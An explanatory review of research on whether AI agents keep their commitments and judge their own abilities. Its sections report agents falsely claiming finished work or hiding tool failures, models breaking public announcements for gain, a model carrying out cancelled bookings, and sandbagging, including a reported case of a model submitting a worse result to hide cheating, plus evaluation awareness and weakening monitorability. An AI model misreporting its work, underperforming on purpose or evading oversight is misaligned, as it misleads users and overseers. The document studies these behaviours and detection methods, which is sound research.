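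The operator knows which of these features a product uses and can tell the model. Tang and colleagues generated their statements of fact from a description of each set-up. An operator who does the same can keep the statement accurate when someone adds or removes a tool. The operator can also add a directive to call any tool that a promise depends on.

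## Do AI agents keep the promises they could keep, and admit when they have not?

An agent with the right tools and enough skill can still break a promise. It may forget the promise or lose track of whether it still applies, drop it because another option brings a greater reward, or stop before the job is finished. A feasible promise gives no early sign that it will fail, unlike the empty commitments that Tang and colleagues counted, so researchers have to compare what the agent does next with what it reports.

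### Remembering at the right moment

Psychologists call the ability to remember to do something later prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested it in language models with a simulated week of 80 steps, adapted from a board game that psychologists use with people. At each step, the agent read a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chose one of three ways to continue. It could also carry out any pending tasks by picking them from a menu that included false ones. Some tasks depended on an event in the scene, some on the time, and others on news in a channel such as email. The agent saw the clock and the email only if it asked for them.

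The score penalizes both missed actions and actions taken at the wrong time. For example, an agent that carries out 65 of 100 due tasks and takes 35 other actions at the wrong time scores 65%. Eight models each ran in eight set-ups. The average score was highest, at 65.1%, in the set-up where the agent could switch on periodic nudges to check its channels. The paper's abstract gives this figure as GPT-5.4's score, but GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%.

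The agents did worst when they had to look for the cue to act. In the best set-up, they carried out about 55% of the tasks that required checking the clock, but only 10% of those that required checking another channel. Automatic nudges every 30 minutes raised the 10% to 16%, but also increased the number of untimely actions from 178 to 489. An agent that promises to book an appointment as soon as a slot opens is therefore especially likely to fail if it has to keep checking for the slot itself. Ordinary software that monitors the booking page and alerts the agent would probably help more than extra nudges.

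The agent also did badly on tasks that it learned about on one day and had to do on another, with no set-up averaging above 50%. The week contained only seven of these tasks, so that figure is rough.

A model that fails to act on a fact can often still recall it. In one scenario from *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi and, many turns later, says that they have arrived. GPT-4o correctly answered at least 98% of direct questions about such facts, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. When it had to bring up the facts unprompted, its success rate fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest.

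In most of these conversations, the user had not asked for a reminder, so a model that didn't give one wasn't breaking a promise. The researchers also tested versions where the user asked for a reminder, which are closer to a commitment. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in scenarios like the one with the cello.

| Conversation | User only mentioned the fact | User asked for a reminder |
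|---|---|---|
| Short | 57.4% | 100% |
| Short, with another request at the crucial moment | 25.0% | 60.2% |
| 40,000 tokens | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| 40,000 tokens, with another request at the crucial moment | 13.0% | 40.7% |

An explicit request helps a great deal, but the last row covers the busy user who asks for a reminder in the morning and is asking for something else when it comes due. Newer models may do better. Across all scenario types, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort raised the matter without being asked in 78% of the long conversations with a competing request. But it also gave needless reminders. In short conversations where the user had already dealt with the problem, it stayed silent only 44% of the time.

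### Losing track of a cancellation

Carrying out a cancelled promise can do more harm than sending a needless reminder, because the agent may book a room or place an order that nobody wants. In the workplace chats of Wei and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B carried out its promise in 69% of runs after the recipient of the promise directly cancelled it. The model would acknowledge the cancellation ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday."), then book the room a few turns later when the condition for booking it was met.

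The larger models rarely did this, but they gave up promises too easily when someone other than the creditor cancelled them. Rank mattered most when the message was vague. When there was no policy on who may cancel, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 86% of runs after a hint from the creditor's manager, but in only 22% after the same kind of hint from a colleague. When the creditor had cancelled a promise and a colleague then told the model to "go ahead with it after all", five of the six models did so in 67% to 100% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in only 8%.

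Losing track of a cancellation and obeying the wrong person need different remedies. Adding one sentence about who can release a promise cut the rate at which Qwen3.8-27B wrongly dropped promises from 64% to 37%, but barely changed how often the smaller models carried out cancelled ones. A note naming the person owed the promise made three of the four models with this second problem carry out cancelled promises more often, because the note still listed the promise as open after that person had cancelled it.

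Wei and colleagues got much better results by giving agents a ledger in which to record each promise and any change to it. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6% of validly cancelled promises, down from 67%, and Gemma-4-12B carried out 4%, down from 53%. But the agents also recorded cancellations by people with no right to make them, in 42% to 85% of the runs where such a person spoke, so they needed the policy as well. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

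A similar to-do list helped less in PM-Bench, raising the average score only from 60.0% to 62.8%. A list can record that a promise is open, but the agent still has to notice when it comes due, which is probably why the gain was small.

### Breaking an announcement for gain

An agent may also remember its promise but gain by breaking it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six games from economics. Each model read the rules, which told it to maximise its own payout. It then read what it had "publicly announced" it would do and what the other players had announced, and chose its action. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

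In the public goods game, each of n players starts with 5 tokens and puts some of them into a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and the players divide it equally. If player i contributes aᵢ tokens, the payoff is

uᵢ = (5 − aᵢ) + 1.5 · (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n

Suppose three players all announce that they will contribute 5 tokens.

| What happens | Payoff to player A | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
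| All three contribute 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A contributes nothing, the others contribute 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Nobody contributes | 5 | 5 |

By breaking its word, A gains 2.5 tokens and each of the others loses 2.5. A player gets back only half of each token it contributes, so it always ends up with more by contributing less, whatever the others do. In the three-player game, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke 83% of their announcements. One announcement in six was to contribute nothing, which a selfish player has no reason to break, so these models broke every announcement to contribute anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 42%, and Qwen3-30B broke none.

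In some games, breaking an announcement harms nobody. For example, if two players have said they will volunteer for a job that needs only one, either can withdraw safely. When the models could gain by breaking an announcement, they did so 72.9% of the time if it did not hurt the group and 38.4% of the time if it did.

The researchers assigned the announcements and used every possible one equally often. A model that ignored its announcements entirely would therefore break half of them in the three games with two options and five-sixths in the three games with six options, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7%. The average for all nine models, 56.6%, was only ten points lower, which suggests that the announcements had little effect on most models' choices. They had the most effect on Qwen3-30B, which broke 29.4%.

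Shi and colleagues also had another model rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements for awareness of the breach. For most models, more than half of the ratings were low, and the lowest rating means that the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly maximising their payoff without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving anyone. This evidence is fairly weak, because the prompt asked for only "brief reasoning" and a model has little reason to discuss an announcement it did not choose.

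### Announcements the models wrote themselves

In a follow-up study, models made their own announcements. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, read the others' announcements and then acted. When all five agents used the same model, the share of broken announcements ranged from zero, for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game, to 98.6%, for Llama-4-Maverick in another. Claude broke 61.9% in a different game, so a model's rate can vary widely between games.

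In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already planned over 90% of the breaches in private. That looks like deliberate deception, unlike the unreflective breaches in the one-shot games. But the format encouraged it, because each agent had to state its intended action and its planned announcement separately.

Some models became more honest with experience. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in the remaining rounds. GPT-5.2 became less honest in the volunteering game, where the share of announcements it broke rose from 10% to more than 30%.

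Agents could break their announcements often without making anyone worse off. In the restaurant, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then nearly always ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and they earned a third less than the Llama agents.

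When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk. According to Shi and colleagues, the resulting payoff differences reached 5 points and lasted all ten rounds.

An announcement in these games probably does not count as a promise. A commitment needs another party who may rely on it, and in the one-shot games the model played alone against a description of other players. It also had not written the announcement, and it was instructed to maximise its payout. Economists call such costless, non-binding statements "cheap talk". The 56.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents break promises to users.

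The announcements in the repeated games are closer to promises, since other agents read each one before choosing what to do. But nobody had asked for them, and the rules did not require agents to keep to them. It seems safe to conclude only that a model with a goal to maximise may give little weight to what it said earlier, unless its instructions or experience lead it to do otherwise. An agent could face a similar conflict if it has promised a customer a refund and its operator tells it to keep refunds low.

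### Stopping early

Agents also leave work unfinished when they have nothing obvious to gain. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a collection of files, such as vetting mathematical proofs or auditing a billing service's code. The jobs were feasible because every tool worked and all the files for a job fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompt also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

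The researchers compared each report with the transcript of the agent's tool calls. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. They use "overclaiming" only for reports of past work, so an inflated forecast wouldn't count. The overclaims they found are false completion claims in the sense used here.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, it misled the user, either by falsely claiming that its review was complete or by not mentioning the unopened files. The table shows five of the models.

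| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews: admitted it | Incomplete reviews: silent | Incomplete reviews: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok made few false claims, but two-thirds of its incomplete reviews didn't mention the files it hadn't opened. A user who reads only the report can't tell such a review from a complete one. Across all twelve models, when a report disclosed no unopened files, the agent had opened every file only 37% of the time.

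Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files to see how the gaps affected the user. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to review the remaining files.

Delegating work improved coverage but not honesty. In a separate experiment, six Claude and GPT models had to hand substantial parts of the review to subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts and directs. The models were generally more likely to open every file. But when they still left a review incomplete, they misled the user in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Within each family, the more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than the less capable ones.

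These rates apply to demanding jobs and shouldn't be read as typical. The researchers chose large collections of files with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus. There were only five jobs, so adding others could change the averages considerably.

The length of the work may explain part of the problem. In Tang and colleagues' test of single replies, GPT-6.1 Sol made no false completion claims. Setting a reminder takes one tool call, so doing it is hardly more trouble than claiming to have done it. Reading a large collection of files takes much more work, but claiming to have read them takes no more effort than claiming to have set a reminder. Training that rewards the appearance of success could widen this gap.

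Agents also hide failures that they could not have avoided. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) disabled the tool that an agent needed to read a file. GPT-4.1 answered the user's question without reporting the failure in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate among eleven models, and Kimi-K2 did so in 97.5%. Reporting the failure would have taken one sentence, so the effort of finishing the job can't fully explain why the agents didn't report it.

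### When another model inherits the promise

If an operator replaces the model before a promise comes due, the new model may be less reliable than the old one. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether a more general commitment, to follow company policy, survives such a change. They gave three models with downloadable weights the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same invented memories of having resisted pressure. Each run had three steps:

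1. The researchers asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. The model chose an action in a workplace scenario, in many cases while somebody pressed it to break a rule.
3. A follow-up message challenged its choice, and the model decided again.

Another language model rated the strength of the commitment in the first answer from 1 to 5, and every model scored 4 or 5 in every run. After the challenge, Gemma4-31B complied with the policy in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM could be due to chance.

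The differences are small, and the runs repeat only twelve basic scenarios. The more useful finding for operators is that the same text affected the models differently. The description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no significant difference to the other two models. None of the three did measurably better when told that its underlying system had changed but its values had not.

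Keeping a promise to a particular person is different from complying with a policy, and the experiment by Wei and colleagues may be a better guide to it, although they did not design it to study replacement. They wrote the agent's promise into the conversation in advance, so every model in effect inherited it from someone else. When nobody had cancelled the promise, the models' failure rates ranged from 8% to 64%, varying far more than the compliance rates in Kang and colleagues' study. The chance that a pending promise is kept could therefore change by much more than three points when an operator swaps one model for another.

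### Forecasting one's own conduct

Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of success on tasks that the experiment then made them attempt. When an agent promises to fix a bug tonight, the outcome also depends on whether it tries. If it has a 90% chance of fixing the bug when it tries and a 60% chance of trying at the right time, the user has a 54% chance of getting the fix. An agent that knew its skill perfectly would still say 90% if it ignored the chance that it wouldn't try.

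Asking an agent how committed it is doesn't reveal how likely it is to follow through. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the models professed strong commitment both in runs where they later complied and in runs where they didn't. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions about their own conduct with what they do and reaches a similar conclusion, describing what language models say about themselves as "generic" in its subtitle.

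A single average for each model wouldn't be much better, because conduct depends so much on the situation. GPT-4.1 gave every requested reminder in short, quiet conversations but only 41% of them in long, busy ones. To predict whether it will keep a promise, an agent would have to consider how long it must wait before acting, whether it will have to look for the cue, what else it will be doing and who might tell it to stop. It can know some of this when it makes the promise, but it would also need a record of how often it has kept similar ones. That record should come from logs of what the agent did, since the agent would often report unfinished work as finished.

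An agent can also do more about a promise it may neglect than about one it may lack the skill to keep. If it probably can't fix the bug, often the best it can do is say so, but if it can fix the bug and may forget to send the message, it can schedule the message before it says yes.

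## When do models claim less ability than they have?

An AI system can let a user down without breaking a promise, by turning away a job it could have done. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug by tonight, and it replies, "I can't do that." The reply fits three situations:

- the agent can't fix the bug;
- it can fix the bug but doesn't know that it can;
- it can fix the bug but chooses not to show it.

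In the first case the reply is accurate. In the second, the agent underclaims by mistake, and the user may pay a programmer for work that the agent could have done. In the third, it underclaims on purpose and misleads the user. A model whose training rewarded cautious promises might underclaim out of habit, without intending to hide its ability, so an underclaim isn't always clearly a mistake or clearly deliberate.

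If an agent says it can't fix a problem but succeeds when asked to try anyway, it had the skill, though its success doesn't explain why it denied having it. If it fails, it may lack the skill or may have held back.

A model that refuses a task on safety grounds may also understate its ability by saying "I can't" about something it is able to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Fable's refusals of such work reflect Anthropic's policy, so users can't judge the model's skill from them.

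### Honest mistakes

There is little measured evidence that models deny having particular tools or skills they have. The most direct evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who found over-refusal in small models with a scheduler but not in GPT-6.1 Sol.

Forecasting studies provide indirect evidence that models sometimes claim less ability than they have. GPT-5.2 underestimated its success at fixing bugs, Claude Opus 5 underrated most of its finished programs, and agents usually expect a job to take longer than it does. But every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident on average, so models do not generally underclaim.

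A model might also assume that it has the limits of older models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and its training data ends in June 2026. Most of what it learned about Claude models must therefore describe its predecessors, unless Anthropic added material about the new model in later training. If it applied those descriptions to itself, it would deny abilities that it has. This mistake is plausible, but it is unclear how often current models make it.

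A model may also understate its ability by declining questions it could answer correctly. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for an abstention. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was about the same because the extra right and wrong answers roughly cancelled out. Mythos 5 may have known some of the answers it withheld, although Mythos 5.1 may simply know more. In either case, Mythos 5 lost few points by abstaining, since answering with an even chance of being right gains nothing on average.

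*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured denials of consciousness, experience and preferences in 115 models and attributed them to the models' training. Nobody can check these denials against the facts, so they can't count as underclaiming in the way that "I have no calendar" can. The paper also found that a denial at the start of a conversation was the best predictor of a denial later in it. If denials of tools follow the same pattern, a user who suspects a false one might do better to start a new conversation than to argue.

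### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. It matters most for dangerous abilities, because developers and governments use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model sandbags, developers may release it with too few safeguards.

Most researchers now define sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation, a definition from work that van der Weij and colleagues first published in 2024. That team found that leading models could do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their general performance, as Cacioli recounts in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026).

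*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes developer-induced from model-initiated sandbagging. In most experiments, researchers cause the underperformance themselves so that they know what ability the model is hiding. Model-initiated sandbagging would arise from objectives or habits the model had learned. Experiments with instructed models can show that models are able to underperform, but they provide little evidence about whether models would do so without an instruction.

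*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises one such experiment. The researchers measured models' normal scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, then asked the models to score lower and compared the results. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to sandbagging, and several proprietary models lowered their scores markedly. The paper concludes that current alignment methods may inadvertently make it easier for models to conceal their abilities. That is true in the limited sense that a model good at following instructions will also follow an instruction to score lower. Someone who gives that instruction before a test could distort the results, but the experiment doesn't show that the models want to do so.

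There is much less evidence of unprompted sandbagging. Cacioli cites 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues in which some frontier models underperformed as part of what Cacioli calls spontaneous scheming. "Spontaneous" may be too strong, because Cacioli also lists that work among ways to induce sandbagging.

### What Anthropic found in its 2026 models

Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked for sandbagging in transcripts of tests for dangerous abilities. It drew 500 at random from tests on biological and chemical weapons and 300 from cybersecurity tests. Another model rated each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs that Mythos had considered sandbagging or done it. No transcript scored above 1. A separate rating for strange behaviour flagged one transcript, in which Mythos had broken down into gibberish. Anthropic also monitored its staff's use of Mythos and found no sandbagging there either.

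If the grading model would have noticed every case, these samples make it unlikely that the true rates were above about 0.6% in the biological and chemical tests and 1% in the cybersecurity tests. But graders do miss cases, and Cacioli cites a 2025 experiment in which frontier models sandbagged undetected 16% to 36% of the time, even though a monitor read their reasoning. If the grader here missed 36% of cases, both limits would still be below 2%. The audit is much less reassuring about a model that could underperform without leaving any sign in its transcripts. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

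The biological and chemical sample came from a version of the model without the usual safety training, because the normal version tends to refuse such questions. This keeps refusals from lowering the scores, but it means the audit didn't examine how the normal version behaves on those tests.

Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1's internal activity found cases of "knowingly failing" a test. An early version of the model apparently recognised that a situation was artificial and then did what the test was meant to detect, such as acting without permission. These were tests of conduct, so failing them made the model look less safe rather than less able.

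*Overview*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 2026 case in which the model used leaked answers to get unfairly accurate results, then deliberately submitted a worse result "so as to appear less suspicious." It did this to hide its cheating, apparently without being prompted. The submitted result may have been no worse than the model could have achieved honestly, in which case the model didn't understate its ability.

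When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's ability to act covertly, it noted a residual risk that the model had sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed. The risk remained because Anthropic had not trained the model specifically on those tasks, which often brings out abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its safety argument with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that this claim may be wrong. The report also considers "diffuse sandbagging" in the company's internal use of its models, where an agent might accept ordinary work and deliberately do it less well than it could.

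Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes a test that finds no problem harder to interpret. Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity in behavioural audits and rated 43% of transcripts at 6 or more out of 10 for awareness of being tested, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means the awareness appeared to influence something the model chose to do. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, finds the wording around these figures unclear and objects that Anthropic gives little idea whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse. The audits concern conduct rather than ability, but a model that can recognise one kind of test can probably recognise others.

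*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The paper doesn't present this as evidence of sandbagging, though it would make sandbagging harder to notice. The findings on sandbagging itself all come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, so they don't show how other companies' models behave.

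### Scoring worse than a guesser

Clinicians who assess people for legal cases have a way to catch some of those who fake an impairment. They require an answer to every question, even from a person who claims not to know. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

A score of 10 is about three and a half standard deviations below that average, and a guesser would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tests. The person is far more likely to be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

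The same method can in principle separate all three reasons for a model to say that it can't answer a set of questions.

| The model says it can't answer, and in fact it | Likely score when it has to answer |
|---|---|
| can't | about 25 |
| can, but doesn't know it | well above 25 |
| can, and avoids most of the right answers | well below 25 |

The test detects only extreme underperformance. A score well below chance is strong evidence that a model is avoiding correct answers, but a model that could score 85 and deliberately scores 45 looks the same as one that can manage only 45. Scores below chance are rare even among people who fake an impairment, so clinicians combine several tests.

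*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the method on three small models told to underperform, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, where random guessing would get 10% right. No model scored below 10% in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama on law.

The instruction had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave their usual answers to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. A more specific instruction lowered their economics scores to 2.4% and 3.0%, far below chance, which shows that they could identify enough correct answers to avoid them.

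Llama followed the instruction, apparently by favouring options in the middle of the list. It chose option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points when it was told to do badly. Favouring the middle options explains why its scores didn't fall below chance. If the correct answers are spread evenly over ten positions, a model that always picks E gets 10% right, the same as random guessing. To do worse, it has to use information about which answers are likely to be correct.

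The order of the options might have caused this pattern, for example if the most tempting wrong answers were at E. In the follow-up, Cacioli rotated the options so that each answer moved to a new position. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. After the rotation, its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall under normal instructions.

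Llama kept the same letter after the rotation on only 37.3% of individual questions, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance for confirmation. So the content of the options still affected which questions got an E, even though the overall share of Es hardly changed.

The 4.3% figure also points to a possible false alarm. Llama rarely chose A, so a tester who used only questions with the correct answer at A would have seen a score well below chance and might have wrongly concluded that Llama was avoiding answers it knew. Testers need to spread correct answers evenly over the positions before they can interpret a low score.

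Cacioli suggests that testers also check how evenly a model's choices are spread, which would have caught Llama immediately. So far, the telltale uneven spread has appeared in only one small model, and nobody knows how often it would lead testers to wrongly suspect a model that was merely under pressure. Cacioli expects the check to work less well on more sophisticated models. The below-chance test could work better on those models if they underperform by recognising right answers and avoiding them, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

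### Self-knowledge and choosing a lower score

A model pretending to be weaker than it is would need a believable score, because testers would notice one far below what they expect. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) argue in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* that to hit a chosen score, a model must know how well it would do if it tried.

Overconfidence gets in the way. Suppose a model would really answer 50% of the questions correctly but believes it would answer 80%. If it aims for 40%, it will think it has to give up half of its correct answers, and it will end up with about 25%. In general, a model that holds back in proportion to its forecast scores roughly

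target × (actual success rate / predicted success rate)

Barkan and colleagues used the models' forecasts for the short Python problems in BigCodeBench to calculate what each model would score if it relied on those forecasts to aim for GPT-4.1's result. They didn't ask any model to sandbag. They assumed that a score below that of Llama Scout, the weakest model in the group, would raise an alarm. Every model would have scored well below that. Claude Opus 4, for instance, would have done significantly worse than GPT-4o-mini, a much less capable model.

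Their conclusion that such sandbagging would be easy to detect depends on the tester knowing roughly what score to expect. If a regulator applies extra rules only to models that score above some threshold, a model that scores lower than it intended still avoids those rules unless somebody finds the score suspicious. A suspicious score is easier to recognize when the developer has tested similar models than when the model is the first of its kind.

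If a model can answer every question on a test, it can't overestimate its ability on that test, so overconfidence won't make it miss a target score. Van der Weij and colleagues found that models could hit a target fairly accurately on questions that all of them could answer. Barkan and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators base thresholds on tests that include extremely hard questions.

This protection may already be weaker than it was in 2025. In the original calculation, newer Claude models came closer to their targets than older ones, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. In Fradkin and Krishnan's later test on software bugs, the average forecasts of the two Claude models were close to their success rates. GPT-5.2's average forecast was too low, so by the formula above it would overshoot a target. However, those bugs were fairly easy for the models, which might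 still be overconfident on harder work.

Better self-knowledge therefore carries a risk. An agent that can tell which jobs it would fail makes better commitments, but the same knowledge would let it deliberately lower its score with more precision. Users benefit every time they rely on a forecast, whereas the harm arises only if a model is inclined to hide its ability, and there is only slight evidence that current models are. The harm could still be large in the rare case where the hidden ability is dangerous.

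Accurate forecasts could also help testers. Suppose a model predicts a score of 80% and gets 30%. If its forecasts have always been within a few points of its results, testers have good reason to investigate. They learn little from the gap if they know the model is usually overconfident. This check works only while the forecasts are honest, and a model hiding an ability would have an incentive to lower its forecast too.

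## Why do models misjudge their own abilities?

Models usually overestimate their chance of success and underestimate the tokens they will need, yet they overestimate how long jobs will take and sometimes deny having tools they have. They also struggle to predict which jobs they will complete. These errors probably have several causes. The main candidates are training text that describes someone other than the model, poor access to the model's own internal states, rewards that ignore or favour confidence, and tools that make a wrong answer look well supported.

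### Learning about oneself from text about others

A model that bases its view of its own abilities on text about people and earlier models is likely to underrate itself on tasks it does better than they do. This fits with models overestimating how long their work will take. It would also fit with models wrongly saying they lack a new tool.

The idea that a model mistakes itself for a weaker predecessor explains overconfidence less well, since such a model should expect to fail more often than it actually does. The model may instead base its estimates on the skilled programmers whose writing it learned from, but then the explanation could fit errors in either direction and predicts neither.

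If the account is right, today's models should underrate later ones. This would matter whenever a provider replaces the model partway through a job. No known study directly tests how well a model forecasts its own progress or its successor's abilities. The nearest evidence concerns forecasts of individual scientific advances, including some in AI. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models to estimate the dates of advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. For advances after each model's training data ended, every model's median prediction was too late, by 4 to 26 months.

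Some of that lateness comes from how the researchers chose the questions. If a model's dates are right on average for a group of similar advances, some advances will arrive earlier than predicted and some later. A collection that closes in March 2026 includes the early arrivals but leaves out those still to come, so the model's dates will look too late. One question avoided this problem by asking about the future. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of agents that operate a computer, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so in May 2026, and every model predicted a later date. But the answer was only a month away, so almost any wrong guess would have been late.

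The age of the training text doesn't explain the differences between models either. GPT-4o's data ends in October 2023 and Llama 3.3's in December 2023. Both estimated dates for the same kinds of events, all after their data ended, but GPT-4o's median error was 26 months and Llama's was 4. Wu and colleagues also collected forecasts that can be scored without the selection problem. For example, GPT-5.4 forecast that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools would rise from 56.8% in April 2026 to 63% by October 2026 and 74% by October 2027.

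### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

People can often tell whether they know a name before they recall it. If a model had similar access to its own states, it could correct what it had learned from text about others. But a correct self-description doesn't prove such access, because the model may have learned the same fact from training data.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They asked models questions such as this: if you had to complete "Near the summits of Mount", what would the second character of your response be? A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The experiment then went as follows:

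1. The researchers recorded what a model, say Llama 70B, actually wrote in response to many prompts.
2. They trained Llama on about 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, with the correct answers.
3. They trained a second model, GPT-4o, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour.
4. They tested both on predicting Llama's responses to new kinds of prompt, without letting either reason in writing first.

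Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35%. This suggests that the examples didn't contain everything there is to know about Llama's behaviour, since GPT-4o should otherwise have done at least as well as Llama.

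The researchers then changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had been relying on memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

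Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would write and then reports the property in question. This would also explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the question concerned a long response, such as the main character of a story they would write or the length of their own reply. A model can't work through a whole story in the computation that produces one word, let alone a job lasting several hours, so this method offers little help with most of the commitments that agents make.

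The ability also needed training. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common behaviour. The training didn't carry over to most other tests of self-knowledge. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it (76.5% against 74.5%).

### Knowing the answer and knowing whether it is right

Predicting success is in one respect harder than predicting what one will write, because success also depends on facts outside the model. A model has almost no advantage over other models in predicting its own success. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned to judge whether their own and each other's answers were correct, and Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did.

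Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suggest why such comparisons might hide some private knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal activity as it read the question or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activity gave little or no consistent advantage. But the two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a classifier that had learned when the other model would succeed was usually right about the first model too.

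When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activity predicted its success on factual questions better than the other model's activity did in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. It still had no advantage in mathematics. They attribute the difference to memory, because models differ in which facts they can retrieve, while hard mathematics is hard for most models. Their main tests used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. If larger models are similar, an agent promising to fix a bug probably has little information about its chances that a well-informed outsider lacks.

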